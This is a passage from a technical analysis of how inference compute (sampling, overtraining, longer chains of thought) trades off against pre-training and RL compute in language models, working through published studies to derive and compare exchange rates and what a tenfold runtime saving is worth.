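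For the comparison, they took a model with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text. What they called an exchange rate was a way of giving both models the same total compute. Let X be the compute for pre-training the small model and Y the compute it will use for all its answers. The model with M times as many parameters costs M(X + Y). To use up the same total, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

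M + 3 × (M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will write in its lifetime divided by the number it read in pre-training. The 3 is the ratio of training to inference compute per token. They tested three values of R. With M = 14, the formula gives:

| R | Multiple of inference compute for the small model | x at which the two models tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 0.57 |
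| 22 | 16 | 0.05 |

The less a developer uses a model, the more training compute they can redirect to each answer. The last column converts each budget into the exchange rate defined earlier. At R = 0.16, for example, the small model uses 258 times its normal inference compute, while the large model uses 14 times the small model's normal amount because it is bigger. The small model therefore uses 1.27 OOMs more inference compute than the large one to replace 1.15 OOMs of training compute, so x is 1.1 if their scores are equal and lower if the small model scores higher.

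The small model with extra inference generally beat the large model on easy and medium questions and when use was light, but generally lost on hard questions and when use was heavy. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made much progress with any amount of inference that Snell and colleagues tried, so no finite x describes those questions. They concluded that training and inference compute "are not 1-to-1" exchangeable. An average x for the whole benchmark would combine questions where inference compute substitutes efficiently for training compute with questions where it is useless, and the average would change if the benchmark had different questions.

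Several choices favoured the small model. The larger one had to answer in a single attempt, though it could also have benefited from more inference. Snell and colleagues left out the compute needed to judge each question's difficulty. They also scaled up the model's size without training it on more text, which isn't the most compute-efficient way to improve a model by pre-training.

### Choosing the training plan and the number of attempts together

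Snell and colleagues took existing models as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked in April 2026 which model a developer should have trained, knowing how many answers it will draw. The developer chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k within two budgets:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

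C_inf is the inference compute available per output token, summed over all attempts. A model with N parameters can make k = C_inf/(2N) attempts, so a smaller model can make more attempts within the same budget.

They predicted performance in two ways. One adds a term to the scaling law for the loss, which here means the negative logarithm of pass@k:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

G and γ are fitted constants, and the new term shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The other method predicts pass@k directly and accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. Ignoring those differences would overstate the benefit of sampling. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the other half. Its average success rate per attempt is 0.1, so pass@10 would be 65% if all problems were equally hard, but the true figure is 45%.

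Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from earlier work and trained 21 new ones with far more tokens per parameter. The eight tests were simple enough for models this small. Four were existing benchmarks covering word prediction, school science and general knowledge. The other four were sets of 1,000 short questions that they generated with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

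Both versions recommend much smaller models, trained on far more text, than the Chinchilla rule does. To test this, Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas to the 85 older models alone and predicted the results of the overtrained ones. The version based on the loss had a relative error of 2.8%, and the version based on accuracy 8.4%. Then they compared the best overtrained model with the best model from ordinary scaling, at the same training compute (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the same inference budget (2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token):

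| Test | Best overtrained model, pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (word prediction) | 49.9% (37M parameters) | 27.3% (455M) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Everyday causes | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
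| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |

The 37-million-parameter model can make 27 attempts within the inference budget, and the 901-million-parameter model only one. The small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or roughly 3,100 per parameter. The results clearly favor overtraining, but scores on three of the benchmarks are close to zero, and picking the best overtrained model separately for each test slightly inflates the overtrained results. The advantage also persisted after fine-tuning on three of the benchmarks. On SciQ, for instance, the overtrained model scored 56.1% after one form of fine-tuning, and the other model scored 29.0%. The recommended degree of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, consistent with earlier findings that heavily overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

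The extended loss formula also implies an exchange rate. Write b for B/D^β, as before, and g for G/k^γ. Adding 1% to training compute through more data lowers the loss in proportion to βb, and adding 1% to inference compute through more attempts lowers it in proportion to γg. At equal performance,

x = βb/(γg)

Every additional attempt reduces g and so raises x. If γ were 0.5, drawing 100 times as many answers would make x ten times as large, unless the developer also trained on more data.

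More efficient inference also changes the best training plan. For a fixed training budget, the formula's best model size satisfies αa = βb + γg. With unlimited inference, g is zero and this becomes the Chinchilla rule. A tight inference budget makes g large and favours a smaller model. If a discovery cuts the compute needed for inference tenfold, g falls, and the best plan shifts back towards a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter. A developer who has already trained a model can only use the saving to draw more answers from it, but can make better use of the saving when training the next one. A conversion that holds the model fixed will therefore understate the value of a large saving. For a small saving the difference is negligible, because small departures from the best size hardly affect the loss. In practice the shift may be modest, as Roberts and colleagues found their recommendations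 relatively stable across the inference budgets they tried.

The formula assumes that training and sampling contribute separately to the loss, and there is evidence against that. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted pass@k on grade-school mathematics to the pre-training compute C of eight model sizes from one family, using

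−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

with separate constants for each k. The exponent α, which measures how quickly training helps, rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. On the harder MATH questions it reached 0.58. More attempts made training more valuable. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds an effect in the other direction in an exactly solvable model, where training improves the returns to repeated attempts. The best policy there invests more in training than a calculation with fixed returns would suggest, until the returns stop improving.

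Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated that overtraining can cut a model's effective pre-training compute by orders of magnitude. They gave every model the same number of attempts, so larger models used more inference compute. Roberts and colleagues, who recommend overtraining, instead gave every model the same inference compute, so smaller models got more attempts. This choice can determine whether the same change in the training plan counts as a gain or a loss.

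The largest models in the 2026 experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, so forecasts for 10²⁵ FLOP of training extrapolate more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Roberts and colleagues plan to test the recommendations at larger scale. They estimate inference compute as 2N per token, which ignores memory traffic and batching. They also score every model by pass@k, so a developer who cannot reliably recognise the right answer would gain less from extra attempts and should probably overtrain less than the formulas imply.

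## Exchange rates in reasoning models that think longer

Sampling many answers helps only if there is a way to identify the right one. A reasoning model can instead use extra inference compute within a single answer, working through the problem, finding mistakes and trying other approaches before it gives a final answer. This removes the need to choose between finished answers, so extra compute can help on questions that have no automatic check.

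### Thinking length as a setting

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the length of a chain of thought adjustable. In a chart OpenAI published, the model's AIME score rose steadily as it used more compute on each answer. Developers now let users set thinking length with either a label, such as low, medium or high effort, or a maximum number of tokens. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can run with thinking switched off or with a budget such as 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

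*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change state step by step, found that similarly named reasoning settings often meant very different token counts in different model families. Anyone measuring an exchange rate therefore has to count tokens, or preferably operations, rather than compare settings by name.

RL improves a model's answers at any given length and teaches it to make good use of much longer chains of thought, which is why RL and longer thinking arrived together. An outsider who compares a reasoning model with its base model sees both effects combined. Separating them requires the scores and token counts of both models, but companies rarely confirm which base model they used.

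A runtime saving lets a trained model think longer but doesn't give it any more RL, so a researcher has to remove the part of the improvement that comes from RL before working out x.

### Pricing reasoning in pre-training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI compared reasoning directly with pre-training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They started with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, for which they had benchmark scores and estimates of pre-training compute. To these they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. With p for the score and C for pre-training compute, a standard curve of this shape is

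ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · log₁₀ C

where a and b are fitted constants. They then took a reasoning model's score and found the compute at which the curve reaches it. Dividing that figure by the pre-training compute of the reasoning model's base gives the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

With GPT-4o as the base, o1 at its high setting had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other models and mathematics tests ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their bases, but they also used far more inference compute, which the CEG leaves out.

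Ho and Berg roughly separated the effects of RL and longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with and without extended thinking. They assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with RL added, which is plausible because Anthropic described it as an upgraded version of that model. They divided its CEG with thinking on by its CEG with thinking off and found that RL and longer thinking had contributed about equally. Turning thinking on multiplied output tokens by 10 to 20.

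They didn't calculate an exchange rate, but their figures imply one. A central gain of 10× is 1 OOM of training compute, and half of that is 0.5 OOM, a factor of about 3.2. Longer thinking provided this half by using 1 to 1.3 OOMs more tokens, so

x = 1/0.5 to 1.3/0.5, or about 2 to 2.6

These values of x measure inference in tokens. If developers split extra training compute evenly between parameters and data, measuring inference in compute instead lowers x by 0.5, to between 1.5 and 2.1.

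The derived range looks too narrow because it assumes the central gain of 10×. If the total gain were 100×, longer thinking would have contributed 1 OOM and x in tokens would be 1 to 1.3. If it were 3×, x would be 4 to 5.5. Both totals lie within the range that Ho and Berg reported.

They also identified a likely bias. Later models in a family have better training recipes as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute caused all of their improvement. This makes b too large, so the curve reaches the reasoning model's score at too little compute and the CEG comes out too low. Correcting the bias would raise the training value of longer thinking and lower x, though nobody has worked out by how much.

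Some of the pairings are also guesses. Ho and Berg thought o3 might have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. They also had too few models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families to fit a curve. At the top of the range, the pre-training equivalent is hypothetical, since there isn't enough text for a run many OOMs larger than the biggest so far.

### How much of the gain comes from length

Ho and Berg noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking switched off. Part of the gain they credited to RL therefore came from longer answers. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) used the same data to correct for this.

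Ord plotted the newer model's scores at several thinking budgets against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the points lay close to a straight line. Ord then extended the line back to the number of tokens the older model had used and compared the predicted score there with the older model's score. The difference is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the newer model's improvement comes from writing more tokens.

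| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The last row is the least reliable because the older model scored close to zero on Mock AIME. A straight line can't continue there, since scores can't go below zero, so Ord recommends a sigmoid. Ord reports that the gain from length remains substantially larger with any sigmoid.

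Ho and Berg attribute half of the gain to longer output and Ord attributes between 63% and 92%, but the exchange rates are similar because Ord also counts more extra tokens. On the MATH questions, the longest chains used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model, or 1.5 OOMs more. If longer output accounts for 82% of a central gain of 1 OOM, x is 1.5/0.82, or about 1.8 in tokens. This calculation is rougher than the earlier one because it treats percentage points as proportional to OOMs of training compute and applies an average gain to a single test.

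### RL compute against thinking length

Ord's estimate that ten times the RL compute helps about as much as three times the inference compute comes from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. One panel plotted the AIME score against RL compute, and the other plotted it against inference compute. Ord read the inference panel as a rise from roughly 20% to 80% over about a hundredfold increase in compute, and the RL panel as a rise from about 33% to 66% over a similar increase. Ord estimated that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase.

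The figure of 10,000 depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the score rises linearly with the log of compute, a gain of 33 points over two OOMs implies that a 60-point gain takes 3.6 OOMs, or about 4,000 times the compute. If the log-odds of a right answer rise linearly instead, so that the score follows a sigmoid, the same gain takes 4 OOMs, or about 10,000 times the compute. The second assumption is more realistic over such a wide range of scores. In either case, x for RL is about 0.5.

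Ord checked the result against later models. On a chart from the launch of o3, increasing RL compute by four orders of magnitude raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%, which fits the slope well. o3 had about ten times the RL compute of o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support because Ord doesn't know how much RL compute GPT-5 used and infers a further tenfold increase from the pattern itself. Other improvements between the models would also make RL look more effective than it was.

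Ord's explanation is that a model learns very little from each operation in RL. In pre-training, it gets feedback on every token it predicts. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026, accepting that scaling inference compute is often more efficient than scaling RL on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. It added that Ord may have understated the returns to inference compute by mostly leaving out methods such as picking the best of several answers. But it thought the evidence on RL was too thin to support the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes and the slopes came from only a few points.

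The objection about the axes has a partial answer. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper version by Ord from November 2025, reproduces a later copy of the OpenAI chart that includes relative compute figures. These confirm the two OOMs on each axis, but they don't add data points or give absolute amounts of compute.

Epoch AI raised a stronger objection about algorithms. It cited a study in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks, although at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's methods have improved that much since 2024, ten times the RL compute would now help as much as ten times the inference compute, and x for RL would be about 1. Some improvement is likely, since OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of its training costs.

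The rate also changes when RL compute is counted as part of total training compute. If, as Ord supposes for illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 took total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, then 0.04 OOM more training compute cut tokens threefold, or 0.48 OOM, and x is about 13. If RL already uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests, another tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total 5.5-fold, or 0.74 OOM, and x falls to 0.64. The effect of RL on the model is the same in both cases, but x differs by a factor of 20 because RL makes up a different share of the total.

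RL also lets models complete some tasks for the first time. Epoch AI notes that no amount of extra thinking would have let earlier models complete many of the long software tasks used by METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can finish. For those tasks, there is no finite exchange rate between inference compute and RL.

### Many models on the same exam

A newer estimate avoids reconstructing how any one model was made. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) asked whether a developer could get around a legal limit on training compute by having a smaller model think longer, and combined benchmark scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

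Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models into bands half an OOM of training compute wide, then grouped their runs by output tokens used. Averaging the ten best scores in each group gave a curve of score against tokens for each band. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

The post describes the gap as 1.4 OOM of inference compute for 1 OOM of training compute, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 OOM. A slip from "14 times" to "1.4 OOM" would explain the difference, but that is a guess. The post presents 1.4 as agreeing with Villalobos and Atkinson's survey. The 1.16 figure also falls within the survey's range of 1 to 2 OOMs, but it doesn't match the survey's 1.45 for sampling with resource-intensive checking.

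Both figures are in tokens. Subtracting 0.5 for the larger models' higher compute per token gives an x of 0.66 or 0.9, but this correction may be too big for recent models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b openly on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute, but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, against 3.6 billion for the smaller. Its compute per token is therefore about 1.4 times as high, whereas splitting the extra training compute evenly between parameters and data would have made it three times as high. For models like these, the correction is about 0.16, and x is between 1.0 and 1.25.

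The comparison also mixes models from different companies and dates. If the models with more training compute are newer on average, some of their advantage comes from better training methods, and x is too high. If distillation produced many of the smaller models, they reach 70% with fewer tokens than their training compute alone would allow, and x is too low. Most of the training-compute figures for proprietary models are estimates. If the real gap between the bands were 0.7 OOM instead of 1, a token gap of 1.16 OOM would give an x of 1.7.

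Another of Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks, a test of reasoning over long documents, showed a token gap of about one order of magnitude between neighbouring bands of training compute. The two tests agree reasonably well, but both results come from the same limited dataset.

The gpt-oss pair provides a cleaner test because one developer released both models together. Ruiloba Portilla compared each model at low and high effort. Two model sizes and two effort levels are enough to estimate α, the points gained per OOM of training compute, and β, the points gained per OOM of tokens. The exchange rate, α/β, is the number of OOMs of tokens needed to match one OOM of training compute.

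The larger model scored higher at every token budget, and β depended on the test. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points per OOM of extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, where models use tools to help simulated customers, the smaller model gained more. For a given α, x on SciCode would therefore be about five times as high for the small model as for the large one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. But each model's slope comes from only two effort settings, so small errors in the scores could change the ratio substantially.

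### From tokens to operations

Counting operations properly is possible for openly published models. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, did so for 19 models on five tests, from school arithmetic to AIME and GPQA Diamond. Their formula includes the cost of attention. For a typical recent design, writing G tokens takes roughly

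20d²G + 2dG²

operations in each layer, where d is the width of the model, meaning the number of values it uses to represent a token. The first term grows in proportion to length and the second with its square.

In a model with d = 4,096, a common width for models with about 8 billion parameters, the two terms are equal at about 41,000 tokens. Thinking for 100,000 tokens instead of 10,000 takes about 28 times as many operations, so 1 OOM of extra tokens uses 1.4 OOMs of extra compute. For very long chains of thought, measuring x in tokens therefore understates it in compute, the opposite of the error caused by model size. Sparse attention removes much of the squared term, so the correction is smaller for models that use it.

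Prucs and colleagues found that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by writing longer chains of thought, and used less compute in total. In these cases, the larger model's extra parameters save no inference compute, and x is zero or negative, as it was for the two Llama 3 models on most of Brown and colleagues' tests. However, the small models' strength may come partly from distillation.

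They also found that 97% of the models used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones. A researcher who compared a model's long answers with its short ones might conclude that thinking longer makes its answers worse, when in fact the model writes more on questions it can't solve. *PetriBench* reports a milder version of the problem. Longer reasoning went with higher accuracy overall on two of its tasks, but the link remained strong across individual responses on only one of them. Measuring x therefore requires changing the thinking budget and giving the model the same questions again.

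### Where longer thinking stops helping

In the study of 19 models, accuracy rose quickly with the logarithm of compute and then flattened. It flattened below 10¹⁶ operations per question on school arithmetic and an easier set of competition problems, but at much higher compute on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Ruiloba Portilla found flattening in models from every half-year period, and in most periods the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. Newer models peaked at higher token counts, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

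The largest controlled test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they learned whether each submission was correct. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written.

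The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the top of its usual range to the largest value tested. The last column divides that gain by the budget increase in OOMs.

| Test | Usual budget → largest budget, in tokens | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
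| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software tests can rise little beyond the usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the budget rose by less than half, and all six models were still improving on that test at the largest budget. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because the test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

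On HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. If a tenfold increase in training compute added the same number of points on HealthBench as on FrontierMath, x would be about a hundred times as high on HealthBench. Using a runtime saving for longer thinking on HealthBench is equivalent to adding almost no training compute. Ho and Berg also found differences between tests. About 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning, and the weak cases included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. They suspect that reasoning helps most where software can verify the answers, because this gives RL a clear signal.

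The gain from larger budgets also depends on feedback during the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 15.5 points when models were told whether their submissions were correct and 8.3 points when they weren't. Even the lower figure overstates the gain for a user with no answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. So x would be higher in ordinary use than in these tests.

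The token counts can't be compared directly with Ruiloba Portilla's either, because McFadyen and colleagues counted the tokens a model read as well as those it wrote, and an agent rereads its earlier work at each step.

With large budgets, newer models generally solved harder problems and solved them more reliably, but their savings in tokens per solved problem were uneven. If training makes longer thinking more productive, β rises with training compute and a single x can't describe the whole range. Better methods also contributed to the improvement between generations, though, so this test can't show how much of it is due to training compute.

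AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability* (2026), expresses the gains on cybersecurity tasks as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings. At the smaller budget, the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, so using twenty times the tokens was equivalent to about 13 months of progress.

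That comparison gives a crude exchange rate. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, 13 months of growth adds about 1.3 OOMs, the same as the increase in tokens, so x is about 1. But some of the progress came from RL and better tools for agents, which the fifteenfold figure leaves out. Effective compute therefore accounts for only part of the progress, which would make x less than 1.

Ord points out that on METR's charts of task length against cost, every AI agent eventually stops improving, while the human line keeps rising because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. In a 2026 comment, Ord guesses that the returns to thinking will also drop somewhat beyond about a million tokens, when a model fills its context window and has to rely on summaries of its earlier reasoning. The models AISI tested kept improving on several tests long after they had begun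 to rely on summaries, but this is limited evidence because nobody ran them without summaries for comparison.

The extra tokens a model uses on long tasks may also reflect a larger job rather than more thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that a model isn't gaining from inference scaling if it uses more compute only because the job is bigger, at the same cost relative to a human worker. Rebuilding a large program, for example, takes more steps than fixing one bug. AISI found that the tokens needed to solve a task rise with the time the task takes a person, even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

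When a model uses up its token budget before finishing a task, the measured gain from more tokens can be very large, and the formula would convert it into a low x and a large training equivalent. But there may be no amount of training compute that would let the model finish within the original budget. Epoch AI observes that scaling RL doesn't seem to pack more steps into each token, so a better-trained model still has to carry out most of the steps. A runtime saving on such a task is still valuable because it lets the model finish at a lower cost.

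## Choosing an exchange rate, and what a tenfold saving is then worth

Anyone converting a runtime saving has to put a number on x, and the measurements from board games, sampling and reasoning models give very different ones. With S = 10, the formula S^(1/x) turns them into these training-compute equivalents:

| Where the rate comes from | x | Worth of a tenfold saving | Training compute it replaces | Inference counted in |
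|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, deeper search | 1.18 | 7.1× | Self-play | Operations |
| Sampling, costly checking | 1.45 | 4.9× | Pre-training | Operations |
| Sampling, cheap checking | 2 | 3.2× | Pre-training | Operations |
| GPQA Diamond, from the token counts | 1.16 | 7.3× | Total training | Tokens |
| GPQA Diamond, rate as stated | 1.4 | 5.2× | Total training | Tokens |
| Longer thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 to 2.6 | 3.2× to 2.4× | Pre-training | Tokens |
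| RL, on Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts | 0.5 | 100× | RL only | Operations |

Leaving out RL, a tenfold saving is worth between 2.4 and 7.3 times the training compute. Errors in x matter much more when x is small. If x is 1.4 ± 0.2, the saving is worth between 4.2 and 6.8 times the training compute. If x is 0.5 ± 0.1, it is worth between 46 and 316 times.

### Pre-training or RL

The 100× in the last row applies only to RL compute, so its effect on the whole training run depends on RL's share. If RL adds 1% to pre-training compute, as it did in the first reasoning models, a hundredfold increase in RL takes the total from 1.01 to 2 times the pre-training compute, which only doubles the run. If RL already uses as much compute as pre-training, the same increase makes the run 50 times as large. In that case a developer would do better to scale up pre-training, which at x = 1.45 needs 4.9 times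 as much compute and makes the whole run about three times as large.

It seems sensible to quote the option that needs less compute, since nobody would choose the other one. That gives about 2× in the first case and 3× in the second, a much smaller spread than the table suggests. An equivalent is close to meaningless unless it is quoted with the stage that grows and that stage's initial size.

The RL rate also changes as models improve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the puzzle score more in models that had seen more games. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If pre-training raises the returns to RL faster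 than the returns to thinking longer, x for RL goes up and a runtime saving replaces less RL compute. A rate read from o1's 2024 charts could therefore be too low for a model with better pre-training.

### Tokens or operations

The GPQA exchange rate of 1.16 is measured in tokens. If a tenfold increase in training compute is split evenly between parameters and text, each token takes about 3.2 times the arithmetic. The rate measured in operations is then 0.66, and the tenfold saving is worth 33× the training compute instead of 7.3×.

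The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the models in the GPQA comparison resemble Ruiloba Portilla's gpt-oss pair, whose arithmetic per token differs much less, x is about 1.0 and the saving is worth 10×. On the even-split assumption, the saving at the Claude rate is worth between 3× and 4.6×, up from about 3×. Counting in operations widens the gap between the two language-model estimates.

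A forecaster who wants to add the result to growth in training compute must measure both x and S in operations. Measuring S in tokens would overstate it in a case like the FrontierMath comparison, where the newer model's tokens cost more.

### Which stretch of the curve, and on which task

A developer who uses a saving for longer thinking raises inference compute above its present level, and the rates from sampling and longer thinking describe that part of the equal-performance curve. Overtraining covers the part below the present level, where extra training reduces the inference compute a model needs. Its average rate of 0.6 would make a tenfold saving worth 46× in training compute. But Epoch AI's reprint of the Villalobos and Atkinson table gives the technique's full range as 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute, a factor of five, which is less than the tenfold saving.

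The average fails outside that range. Suppose a developer starts with the recipe that minimises training compute, then shrinks the model tenfold while keeping the loss the same. With the Chinchilla exponents, the smaller size alone accounts for almost 99% of the reducible loss, so matching the original loss takes about 850,000 times as much text and 85,000 times as much training compute. With the exponents that Sardana and colleagues fitted to heavily overtrained models, training compute rises only 12-fold. The training-compute equivalent of a tenfold saving from overtraining could therefore be 12×, 46× or 85,000×, depending on how one extends a curve past the runs it was fitted to.

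Differences between tasks can be just as large. In their Epoch AI analysis, Ho and Berg found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Suppose the gains were 40× and 10×, thinking accounted for half of each gain in orders of magnitude, and it used 20 times as many tokens on both tests. The tenfold saving would then be worth 4.1× on Mock AIME and 2.4× on GPQA Diamond.

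The method of estimation matters even for one model on one exam. According to Epoch AI, GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord attributes 15 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement on that exam to writing roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens, which works out to 8 to 12 points per OOM. Dividing 12 by these rates gives an x of 1.0 to 1.4 in tokens, so a tenfold saving is worth 5× to 9× in training compute. Ho and Berg's figures for the same model gave about 3×. Better training recipes probably account for some of the 12 points, so the true x by this method may be lower still.

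A saving can also be worth almost nothing if the model wouldn't benefit from thinking longer. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, scores each model on a log-odds scale at each thinking level. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 between the low and high settings. GPT 5.4 Pro gained 0.012 between high and extra-high, within the margin of error.

A forecaster who can't measure a rate and wants the equivalent in pre-training compute can reasonably choose an x between 1 and 2 for tasks where longer thinking still helps. A tenfold saving is then worth 3× to 10× in pre-training compute, or about 5× in the middle of the range. The GPQA figure of 33× falls outside this range only because it relies on an assumption that looks doubtful for recent models.

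### How a rate gets passed on

Erdil rounded Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb to an x of exactly 1. Ord's essay for Forethought combined their survey with Jones's Hex result and gave a range of 1 to 2. In his October 2025 essay on how well RL scales, Ord gave a single figure instead, writing that Jones and Epoch AI both estimate that it takes roughly 1,000 times the inference compute to match 100 times the training compute. That is an x of 1.5, the middle of the earlier range, and it makes a tenfold saving worth 4.6×.

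Jones's own estimate doesn't support this. By that estimate, each tenfold increase in training compute replaces a factor of 15 in inference compute, so a hundredfold increase replaces a factor of 225 (15 × 15), not 1,000. Searches in the experiment ranged from 1 to 512 nodes, so no single network's search could have shrunk a thousandfold anyway. All of the training was also self-play, which is closer to RL than to pre-training on text.

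Ord's figure of 1,000 times the inference compute is a fair summary of the survey, but it is more than four times Jones's figure. In the survey, when samples are hard to check, about 800 times the inference compute substitutes for 100 times the training compute. However, the measured range covers only one order of magnitude of training compute, and the comparison needs two. When samples are easy to check, the range is long enough, but the trade takes 10,000 times the inference compute.

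Ord then extended the comparison to RL. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of its predecessor, and matching one such step takes 1,000 times the inference compute. OpenAI's charts suggest that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so the step would take 1,000², or a million, times the RL compute. Ord called this an educated guess. Replacing the 1,000 with Jones's 225 gives 225², or about 50,000.

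The practical conclusion hardly changes. Ord estimated that a millionfold increase over Grok 4's training would use five years of the world's electricity. A 50,000-fold increase would still use about three months' worth.

The RL half of the chain is weaker than the inference half. It rests on a few points from charts for a single company's models, and the longest of those charts covers four OOMs of RL compute, while the chain needs six. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how far such curves can be extended by fitting a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. Both fitted almost perfectly, but over the next 150 steps one run stayed closer to the line and the other levelled off. Those 150 steps nearly doubled the compute, whereas six OOMs is about twenty doublings. Predictions held up well on mathematics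 and were less reliable on coding and planning.

If the S-shaped curve is right, extra inference can't be converted into training compute beyond some point. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes RL gains with a curve that levels off, and finds that the ceiling differs between training methods. Suppose a method can't take a model beyond 80% on a test, but longer thinking takes it to 85%. Then no amount of RL compute with that method is equivalent to the extra thinking.

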